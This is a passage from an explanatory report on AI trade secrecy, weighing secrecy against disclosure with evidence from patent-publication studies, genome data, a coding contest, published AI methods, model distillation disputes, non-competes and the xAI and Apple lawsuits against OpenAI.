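Png's research result has several weaknesses as a guide to AI. It is an association, and a state may have passed the statute partly because its technology companies were already growing. Legal scholars also disagree about what the statute did, and Hussinger (2026) notes in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* that some think it narrowed protection compared with earlier court decisions. Png's scores rise in most states, but many of those states start at zero, and some had little or no case law before the statute. Some of the benefit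 may therefore have come from having a clear rule rather than a stronger one.

AI developers already have clear trade secret rules at both state and federal level. The effect of giving companies a trade secret statute for the first time is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government made a developer publish information such as its training compute. Risch argues in *The marginal utility of trade secrets* that an economic analysis should count only the protection that trade secret law adds to contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Without trade secret law, a developer could still lock its servers and hold its staff to confidentiality agreements.

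It is still unclear whether the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 led companies to do more research. Hussinger followed 7,590 listed American companies from 2011 to 2023 and recorded whether their annual reports mentioned trade secrets. After the Act, mentions rose more in industries where secrets had mattered more beforehand. Companies evidently noticed the law, but Hussinger did not test its effect on how much research they did.

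*Appropriability and the timing of innovation* (Dechenaux, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2003) provides more direct evidence about investment decisions. It examines companies that had licensed inventions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and still had to turn them into products. Companies were much less likely to give up their licences where patents and secrecy offered more effective protection. But the inventions already existed, so the result is weak evidence about whether anyone would have funded the original research.

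### Whether developers would invest anyway

A frontier developer has protections besides secrecy, and compute is the easiest to measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, techniques the whole field shared, and the developer's own methods.

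Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where the amount used to train the leading models grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Techniques shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Developers' own methods also mattered, but mostly for smaller models, where some companies used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. A rival that learned a frontier developer's methods but lacked its chips would therefore still have built a much weaker model than the developer's best.

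That is good evidence against the strong claim that frontier research would collapse without secrecy, but it applies less to competition among the leaders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have enormous amounts of compute, so it protects them less from one another than from newcomers, and a better method could decide which of them is ahead. Compute also gives little protection against theft of the weights, because a thief gets the finished model without paying for the training run.

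The data are also old for this field. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than it did in the years Mertens and colleagues studied. Better methods may be part of the reason, and if so, secrets could now be worth more.

Companies have also funded large models without keeping everything secret. OpenAI paid for GPT-4 after disclosing much of how it had built GPT-3, and Moonshot AI paid to train Kimi K3 and then gave away the weights. It doesn't follow that companies would fund the most expensive models on the same terms, since open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months.

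Customer relationships and brand probably also protect a developer's investment. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, sales and service protected more new products than patents did. A business that has built its software around one developer's model has a reason to stay when a rival catches up, though the rival may still persuade it to switch with a large enough price cut.

Defenders of secrecy reply that small firms have few of these advantages. A start-up has no scarce chips, famous name or large sales force, and may depend on a single idea. It is also less able to rely on patents, because Cohen and colleagues found that the cost of defending a patent in court deterred smaller firms more than larger ones. In the example, a start-up might earn nothing once a large rival copied its product, and would then need a lead of 8.3 months to recover the same $500 million.

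The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Png found the increase in research among larger companies, not small ones. Secrecy also keeps small developers from learning what others know. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, every major developer got more performance out of its compute than the small developers did on average. A small AI company may well need to protect its one good idea, yet still gain more from reading its rivals' methods than it would lose by publishing its own. Stricter secrecy could also hurt the company by making it harder to hire experienced staff.

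### When secrecy is worth its cost to society

A developer can benefit from secrecy even when society does not. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that trade secrecy is socially desirable only to the extent that disclosure would stop innovators from recovering investments that others could free-ride on. They point out that companies can often recover these investments without secrecy, for example by being first to market, offering a product that becomes more useful as more people join, or holding patents and copyrights.

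The extent of free-riding matters a great deal in AI. Suppose that $100 million of the $500 million in the example went on finding the method and $400 million on a training run that any imitator would have to repeat. Publishing the method lets others free-ride only on the $100 million. A newcomer that could earn at most $10 million a month for 24 months, or $240 million, would not spend $400 million to enter the market, so the developer would lose nothing to it by publishing. But a rival that was about to train a new model anyway could use the published method at almost no extra cost, so disclosure to that rival could do real damage.

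Cofone and Strandburg also doubt that secrecy lasts for the right length of time. Trade secrets have no fixed term, and the law relies on reverse engineering and independent discovery to end them after a period roughly in proportion to the original investment. The article is mainly about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Competitors can hardly reverse engineer these because they see only scattered decisions and lack the data behind them, so a cheap system may stay secret as long as an expensive one. Frontier training methods are similarly hidden, but several rich companies are looking for the same improvements, so independent discovery should come sooner.

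Economists have no complete theory for weighing these effects. Lemley wrote in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008) that courts and scholars had struggled for over a century to explain why the law protects trade secrets at all. Hadfield and Koh wrote in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, that economists have carefully worked out the trade-off in patent and copyright law between preventing free-riding and creating monopolies, but have no "correspondingly robust economic account" of trade secret and confidentiality law.

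The chapter describes a gap in the economic theory of trade secret law in general, although it raises the issue because regulators may need information that AI companies now keep to themselves. It cites two partial accounts, a 1991 article by Friedman, Landes and Posner and a more recent one by Chiang.

Even with a better theory, outsiders would find it hard to apply Cofone and Strandburg's condition to a particular model. They would need to know the cost of the research, the earnings before and after copying, and how long a rival would take to catch up. Developers seldom publish those costs or earnings.

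## How secrecy slows or redirects follow-on research

When a developer keeps a method secret, other researchers cannot build on it, and rivals may spend money rediscovering it. If the developer announces a result without disclosing the method, outsiders cannot check the result.

Suppose three developers each spend $100 million looking for the same training technique, and all of them find it. Together they have spent $300 million to learn the same thing. If the first had published its finding before the other two started, those two would together have saved $200 million, or $100 million if they were already halfway through.

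There is no saving if the prospect of sharing stops the first developer from looking. Say the technique is worth $1.1 billion to society, and *p* is the probability that an expectation of publishing puts everyone off the search. The net benefit in millions of dollars is then

with secrecy: 1,100 − 300 = 800

with publication: (1 − *p*)(1,100 − 100) = 1,000(1 − *p*).

Publication is better if *p* is below 20%. For a technique worth $500 million the limit is 50%, so the risk of discouraging research matters most for the most valuable discoveries. These calculations leave out follow-on research. If publishing the $1.1 billion technique also led outsiders to build things worth $600 million, publication would be worth 1,600(1 − *p*), and it would be better if the risk that nobody looks were below 50%. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar point about competitors, who can use disclosed information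 to free-ride or to improve on it.

Some duplicated research is useful. Three teams may find three versions of a technique, one of them much better than the others, and a second team that gets the same result as the first confirms it.

The answer therefore depends on how much disclosure increases follow-on research and how much it discourages original research. The best measurements of both come from outside AI.

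### What inventors did with more to read

Until late 2000, American inventors could keep a patent application secret until the patent office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law made the office publish most new applications 18 months after filing. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) examined 316,563 American patents that each had a European "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published at 18 months, so the law changed only how soon the American twin appeared. In the 2023 journal version, they estimate that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half.

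After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their twins, although the effect on citations was negative over the first three years. They also received their first few citations 25–29% sooner, but part of that speedup is automatic because nobody can cite an application they cannot see.

Hegde and colleagues also found some evidence of less duplication. The most similar patents overlapped about 2% less in their technical categories, while more distantly related patents overlapped more. Inventors seem to have repeated each other's work less and borrowed from it more. But the drop in overlap is small, and it did not appear when the researchers compared the patents' text instead of their categories.

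The study's main weakness is that American inventors could already read the European twin. If many did, the true effect of disclosure is larger than the estimate. The estimated effect was indeed larger for inventions with a twin in Japan, where the patent office publishes in Japanese.

Easier access to documents that are already public has a similar effect. Before the internet, inventors could read the full range of American patents only at the patent office near Washington and in a few designated libraries. There were 20 such libraries in 1975 and at least one in every state by 1997. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library with patenting around other libraries that held government documents, usually in the same state. Patenting rose by 8–20% near the patent libraries. Most of the increase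 came from patents containing words that were new to the region but already in use elsewhere, which suggests that local inventors were picking up ideas from what they read. Patents with words new to the whole country did not increase.

Libraries had to apply to join the scheme, so some may have applied just as local invention was about to increase anyway. The effect was strongest in chemistry, where a patent shows the exact molecule. In an earlier survey, inventors in chemistry said reading patents saved them 25 hours, while those in electrical engineering said it saved them only three. The value of a disclosure evidently depends on how completely it describes the invention, and many of the documents AI developers publish with their models leave out the method.

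Furman and colleagues also describe how another company's patent led Pfizer to a successful drug. By 1980 Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was close to giving up. Its chemists then came across a patent belonging to Pliva, a Yugoslav company, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified the molecule and filed their own patent six months after Pliva's appeared. The drug, Zithromax, reached annual sales of $2 billion, and Pfizer took a licence from Pliva.

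### What happened when governments or companies restricted knowledge

During the Second World War the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders in November 1945, so an application filed in 1940 could stay hidden for years and one filed in 1945 only for months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared these patents with others from the same field and year. Secret patents filed in 1945 were later nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention temporarily.

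The pattern held only for inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Contractors inside it could ask permission to share secret inventions, which may explain why their patents show no such loss. If so, confidential disclosure can preserve some follow-on research, at least among people allowed to know the secret.

The secrecy orders also withheld patent rights and could keep products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from ordinary patents. Some of the missing follow-on work may therefore be due to the lack of products or patent rights, rather than to secrecy itself.

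Limits on how information may be used can also hold back researchers who are free to read it. Celera, a private company, competed with the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of its chemical letters. In 2001 Celera let anyone view its data and let academics use it for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. Celera's control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, and the project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

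Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at first. By 2009, about 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of other genes sequenced in the same year. The public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, so Celera's were probably already less promising. After allowing for this, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

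Comparing Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003 avoids most of that problem, because earlier research interest in a gene did not predict its release year. Years later, scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year of restriction.

This tests restricted use more than secrecy. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that outsiders can download or query but may not freely build on.

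### Whether disclosure discouraged the original research

The US law requiring publication of patent applications at 18 months does not seem to have harmed inventors or stifled new inventions, although 26 Nobel laureates warned the Senate in 1999 that it would. Companies whose patents the law exposed about 16 months sooner increased their research spending by about 4% relative to less exposed companies, according to Hegde and colleagues. Inventors also found buyers sooner. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that licensing deals in the biomedical industry came about ten months earlier after the change.

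But these inventors expected a patent when they published. Once it was granted, they could claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention since publication. A developer that publishes an unpatented training method has no such protection. Applicants who particularly valued secrecy could also opt out by giving up foreign patents, and about 9% did. So the study is good evidence that disclosure combined with legal exclusivity did not reduce research, but weak evidence about disclosure alone.

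The prospect of exclusive sales could also speed research up. Celera set out in May 1998 to sequence the genome within three years and planned to sell its data. The public project, which had been aiming for 2005, then moved its target to 2003. If Celera entered because it hoped for exclusive sales, that hope may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, even though Celera's restrictions slowed work on the genes they covered. Williams did not try to measure which effect was larger.

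### A contest with and without sharing

Patents and sequenced genes are finished results, but AI researchers must also decide how much to share while they are still working, including half-finished code and failed ideas. The closest evidence on that choice comes from an experiment in Boudreau and Lakhani's *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015).

A two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for prizes, drew 733 sign-ups. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that could work out which gene segments made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored each program for accuracy and speed, and participants could see their scores and resubmit as often as they liked.

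Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill. In the closed group, people could see each other's scores but not their code. In the open group, all submitted code appeared immediately, and anyone could reuse it. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, the top five programmers got all of it. In the open group, the top five got half, and the other half went to people whose code the winners said they had used.

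| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced effort, but the open group still produced by far the best program. Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed one, and they reported working about 10 hours each, compared with 14 in the closed group. Of the open group's 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, reading 34 programs each on average. Their scores rose together as they built on one another's improvements, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently.

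Sharing also narrowed the range of approaches people tried. Three experts classified every program by which of ten basic techniques it combined, and found 19 combinations in the open group and 27 in the closed one. Part of this gap arose because the open group made fewer submissions. It tried a new combination about once every five submissions, compared with about once every twelve in the closed group. But each active person in the open group also tried slightly fewer approaches, and the group's submissions were more concentrated on a few promising ones.

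Convergence helped here because people converged on good approaches. On a problem where the leading early approach is a dead end, an open group might keep pursuing it while a closed group stumbled on something better. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore warn that the open group's higher score may not generalise. They expect to find the trade-off elsewhere, with early sharing making reuse easier but weakening incentives and narrowing the search.

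The trial also had only one group for each set of rules, so a few unusually able people could have produced much of the difference in the best score. The third group's best score fell between the other two, which makes this less likely. That group tried almost as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score of the three. One trial cannot show that delayed sharing works best, but it suggests that an embargo like Google DeepMind's can preserve some of the benefits of publication if the paper eventually appears.

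The experiment probably understates the effect on incentives at the frontier. The programmers risked a few hours for a few hundred dollars, and the rules paid them for code that others reused. A developer deciding whether to fund a $100 million search has far more to lose and usually gets nothing when a rival uses its method.

### What published AI methods let others build

No comparable experiment seems to exist for frontier AI. The evidence is anecdotal because it consists of individual cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had published more or less.

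A company that publishes its research can benefit from a rival's follow-on work if the rival publishes too. Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI used part of it to build the first GPT, which it trained on about 7,000 unpublished books and then adapted to particular tasks. GPT beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve language tests, and OpenAI published the method. In October 2018, Google researchers responded with BERT, a transformer that read text in both directions, and made one version the same size as GPT to compare the two directly. Google later used BERT in its search engine.

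It is harder to say how much of this depended on the 2017 paper. Researchers had already published attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, in 2014, and somebody else might have found a similar design. The field's later convergence on transformers resembles what happened in the open group of the programming contest. Nobody knows whether it saved an enormous amount of effort or drew researchers away from a better design.

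The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a more recent example in January 2025 with its *DeepSeek-R1* report, which explained how to train a model to reason through hard problems. OpenAI had shown four months earlier, with its o1 model, that such training worked, but had disclosed little about how to do it. DeepSeek's recipe was surprisingly simple. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score relative to the others:

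score = (*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If one answer in four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. It doesn't need a person to grade the reasoning or a second model to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek reported that this training alone raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

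Others began building on DeepSeek's report almost at once. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues said they had reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had started a public project, Open-R1, to recreate the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By mid-February, the project had published 220,000 maths problems with worked solutions.

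The report also described two methods that had failed for DeepSeek. One rewarded the model for individual steps of its reasoning, and the other searched through many possible continuations of an answer. Companies rarely publish failures, although learning of one can save a rival as much money as learning of a success. But a published failure can also narrow research by putting people off an idea that would have worked with more computing power or a better design.

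These reproductions show that researchers could use the report quickly and cheaply, but not that outsiders could have built R1 from it, since a small model that solves one kind of puzzle is far less capable than a leading one. DeepSeek also released R1's weights, and Open-R1 used the model to write its worked solutions, so the speed of the follow-on work was not due to the report alone.

Partial disclosure can lead to duplication. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, predicted in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that DeepMind would be less ready to release projects like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. DeepMind had already withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 when it described the model in *Nature* in May 2024. By September, the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai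 Discovery had each released a similar model. DeepMind published the code in November, for non-commercial use. A full release in May would have made part of this rebuilding unnecessary, though companies wanting a commercial version would have had to do some of it anyway.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Researchers who cannot check a claim have to decide whether to trust it, and they may spend months on a method that doesn't work or ignore a useful one.

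A dispute over chip design shows how long uncertainty about a published result can last. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the components of a chip in under six hours and match or outperform human engineers. Some of the main tests used Google's own chip designs, which the company did not release. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce the work on public designs and found that older methods generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the team had skipped an important training stage and used much less computing. By then Google had released much of its code, but outsiders still could not repeat the tests on the original chips.

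Secrecy also makes claims about language models hard to check. Outsiders can repeat a public test on a closed model, but they cannot rule out that the model memorized the answers. Claims about training, such as that a new method halved the computing needed, are even harder to check. Outsiders would need the method and, in many cases, enough computing power to train two large models for comparison.

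### Fast progress under secrecy

An obvious objection to the claim that secrecy harms research is that AI has improved very quickly while its leading developers have become more secretive. For example, METR's analysis of the loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 found that loss had fallen much faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

The objection rules out the critics' strongest claim, that secrecy would bring the field to a halt. It cannot show whether progress would have been faster or slower with more openness, because too much else changed at the same time. Developers trained their leading models with far more computing power, and they continued to build on methods from the more open years, especially the transformer. Success may also lead to secrecy, since a company has more reason to guard research that is going well and is worth a great deal of money.

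The programming contest shows that visible progress can be misleading. Someone who watched only the closed group would have seen 319 submissions, 27 approaches and a best score of 71, and would have had little reason to think that secrecy was holding it back. Only the open group's score of 100 showed how much better a program could be. Frontier AI has no second group for comparison, so observers cannot tell how much secrecy is slowing progress, and critics cannot claim that openness would have produced more.

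## How secrets leave a company: staff moves, copying and lawsuits

Keeping a method secret slows other researchers only until they learn it. Rivals may discover it themselves, hire people who know it, study the developer's product, or use distillation, which means training a model on that product's answers. Thieves can also take it. The law forbids theft and mostly allows companies to hire each other's staff, but whether it allows distillation is unsettled.

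### What departing staff take with them

If the engineer who wrote the data filter described earlier leaves for a rival, the law lets them use their general skill at building filters in the new job. The exact rules that this filter applies remain the old employer's trade secret, even if they exist only in the engineer's memory. Other knowledge is harder to classify, such as how much a better filter is likely to help. A record of failed experiments can also be a trade secret, but an engineer who has watched an idea fail is unlikely to propose it again, so the new employer avoids repeating the failure without anyone disclosing it.

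Senior researchers carry much of this knowledge. In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day of each other, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models and co-wrote the transformer paper, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. A confidentiality agreement can forbid departing researchers to describe a particular method, but it can't stop them from drawing on their experience when they decide what to try next.

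Files are easier for a court to deal with, because an employee who copies source code to a personal account takes an exact copy that the former employer can often trace through its computer logs. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

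Outsiders steal secrets too. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Stolen research notes may explain how a model is built, but the thief still has to pay for the training. Stealing the weights provides a finished model, though it reveals little about how to build the next one. Both kinds of theft are illegal, but a lawsuit is of little use against a thief who is abroad or unidentified.

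### Reverse engineering and distillation

Reverse engineering is lawful in principle, but it reveals little about a closed model, because users see only the model's answers and cannot work out from them how the developer filtered the training data. It reveals more about an open-weight model, since anyone can inspect the architecture and parameters.

Distillation means sending a model many carefully chosen questions, saving the answers and training another model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. To distill someone else's model, a copier needs only ordinary access to the service and doesn't have to know how the developer built the model. The copier acquires some of the model's abilities but little of the research behind them.

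Developers say distillation happens on a large scale. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, describes Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as busy customers. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs for training. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the matter. American companies also distil their rivals' models. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's.

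Distillation could save a developer a lot of money, but the savings are easy to exaggerate. Tishler contrasts the reported cost of developing GPT-5, more than $2 billion, with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was built partly through distillation. The R1 figure covers only the marginal cost of training compute, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Misappropriation or breach of contract

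As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on whether distilling another company's model is misappropriation. The argument that it is lawful starts from the rule allowing reverse engineering, since the copier pays for a product on public sale and studies how it behaves. The developer also provides the model's answers to users who may owe it no duty of confidence, so a single answer is hardly a secret.

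The developer can reply that its secret is the abilities behind the answers, which it offers only through a service it controls. The most useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a quote, but the court held that collecting quotes on a scale no human could manage might still be an improper means of acquiring the database behind them.

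Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. The comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's secret was a collection of quotes and the bot copied a large part of it. Distilling a language model produces a different set of weights that imitates some of the model's behaviour, rather than a copy of stored answers. The decision also does not bind federal courts in California, where several frontier developers are based.

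The developer's case is probably strongest when the copier used false accounts, because the federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. It is weaker against a customer who signed up honestly, paid the normal price and then broke the terms of use.

That customer may still be liable for breach of contract. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. A contract claim does not require the developer to prove that anything was secret. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a start-up does not breach the original developer's terms by downloading an open-weight model that someone else made by distillation. The start-up might still be liable under trade secret law if it knew or had reason to know where the model's abilities came from. Contract damages may also be smaller than an award for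 misappropriation, because they normally cover only the developer's loss.

Either claim can fail for lack of evidence. A company might say that it used a rival's model only to check its own, which is a common and legitimate practice. Musk offered a similar explanation for xAI's conduct. Checking and distillation both involve asking many structured questions and saving the answers, so the rival would have to show how the company used those answers.

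If courts rule that distillation is lawful reverse engineering, developers will rely more on contracts and technical defences, such as blocking suspicious accounts or hiding a model's reasoning. Those defences could also obstruct outside researchers who need to send a model thousands of questions to study it.

### Non-competes and paid leave

Confidentiality agreements allow an employee to join a rival but forbid disclosing the old employer's secrets, with exceptions for whistleblowers. They are hard to enforce because the old employer cannot hear what the employee tells new colleagues. A non-compete clause is easier to enforce because it bars the employee from joining a rival at all for a fixed period, so the old employer only has to find out where the person works. However, it also blocks people who would never have disclosed anything.

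Some employers put departing staff on "garden leave", paying them a salary while they do no work and cannot start elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind has kept some staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals for months after they quit, and that some senior researchers had to take a full year of paid leave. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that employees contacted him every week "in despair" over the terms. Microsoft was competing to hire such staff, so it stood to gain from weaker non-competes.

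A year's leave is long compared with the leads that matter in AI. In the earlier example, a developer needed a lead of about five months to recover its research costs. If rivals would find a method themselves within eight months, the last four months of the leave don't protect that method and only keep a skilled person away from those rivals. A longer wait makes more sense for someone who knows the plans for a model still a year from release.

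British courts enforce non-compete clauses that they consider reasonable. California courts do not enforce them against ordinary employees, and in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. TechRepublic reported that some of DeepMind's British researchers were considering moving to California to escape their clauses. Moving may not free them completely, since a British court need not follow California's rule.

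An employer without a non-compete can sometimes rely on the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets a court block a move to a job so similar to the old one that the employee would inevitably use the former employer's secrets. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court upheld an order that had kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months. California rejects the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court refused to adopt it because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete (Tishler, 2026, *XAI V. OpenAI*). The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also prohibits orders that prevent someone from taking a job, and it does not let courts impose conditions on the job merely because of what the person knows.

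AI developers in California have few ways to delay an employee's departure. They can offer more money or sue after they find signs of theft. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growth of such lawsuits to competition for engineers and the relative lack of other intellectual property protection for AI.

### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. xAI alleged that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material. In August it sued Li, and in September it sued OpenAI, claiming that the company had encouraged the thefts.

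OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that "mere access is not misuse". Li had never worked for OpenAI. Fraiture had worked there, but by xAI's own account deleted the code while on garden leave from xAI, before starting at OpenAI. To state a claim under the federal statute, xAI had to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or was legally responsible for someone who had.

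Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to refile. The complaint described what employees did before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. An OpenAI recruiter had talked to Li and Fraiture over the encrypted app Signal, and they had downloaded xAI files while negotiating their job offers. But xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the files or made its offers conditional on them.

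xAI's next version concentrated on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting. OpenAI had earlier denied that any such presentation took place, but at this stage a judge generally has to assume that the alleged facts are true. Lin still found them insufficient. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge said that interviewers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) confirms that xAI may not amend its complaint again. Unless xAI wins an appeal, the case is over. Its separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still pending at the time of the ruling.

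xAI had partly undermined its own case. Soon after suing Li, it obtained a temporary order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI then withdrew the job offer. The order may have protected the secrets, but, as Tishler points out, it also left xAI with no basis for saying that OpenAI had used them through Li.

The ruling means that xAI could not allege enough to go further, not that OpenAI never received any of its secrets. Such allegations are harder to make in AI. A manufacturer may be able to recognise its own process in a competitor's product, but nobody outside OpenAI can see whether a piece of stolen code helped train a model. The company that sues could find out by demanding internal documents, but usually only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Tishler suggests looking for outward signs, such as an unexpected jump in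 a rival's abilities, but that would be weak evidence in a field where abilities often jump.

### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple has so far done better than xAI. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, io Products (a hardware start-up OpenAI had bought), and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. The case concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple alleges that the defendants extracted confidential information about product design, manufacturing, testing and suppliers from people who had worked at Apple. OpenAI denies this and says Apple is trying to discourage its own staff from leaving.

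By August, Apple was accusing at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. With Tan and Liu, that makes at least 13 of the roughly 400 people who have moved from Apple to OpenAI, or about 3%. Even if all of Apple's accusations are true, nearly everyone who moved may have taken only their skills. But a few people can take a lot of information, and Apple may not have identified everyone who did.

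At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said the court was "highly likely" to order OpenAI to stop using Apple's proprietary information. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) adds that Davila was less willing to let Apple search every device that might hold its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, described a narrower arrangement, in which OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices.

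Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files about unreleased OpenAI hardware to personal accounts. The files allegedly included images, engineering data and supplier information. OpenAI also alleged that the employee had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for the claims.

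On 27 November, OpenAI filed counterclaims based on the accusation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then preventing them from separating their own material from Apple's when they leave. If that is true, some employees may have kept Apple files unintentionally, and Apple could find it harder to show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Apple called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case, which it said was about deliberate theft.

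The trade secrets dispute between Apple and OpenAI is not due to go to trial until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports Apple's claim that a court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, though such an order would not decide whether OpenAI had stolen anything.

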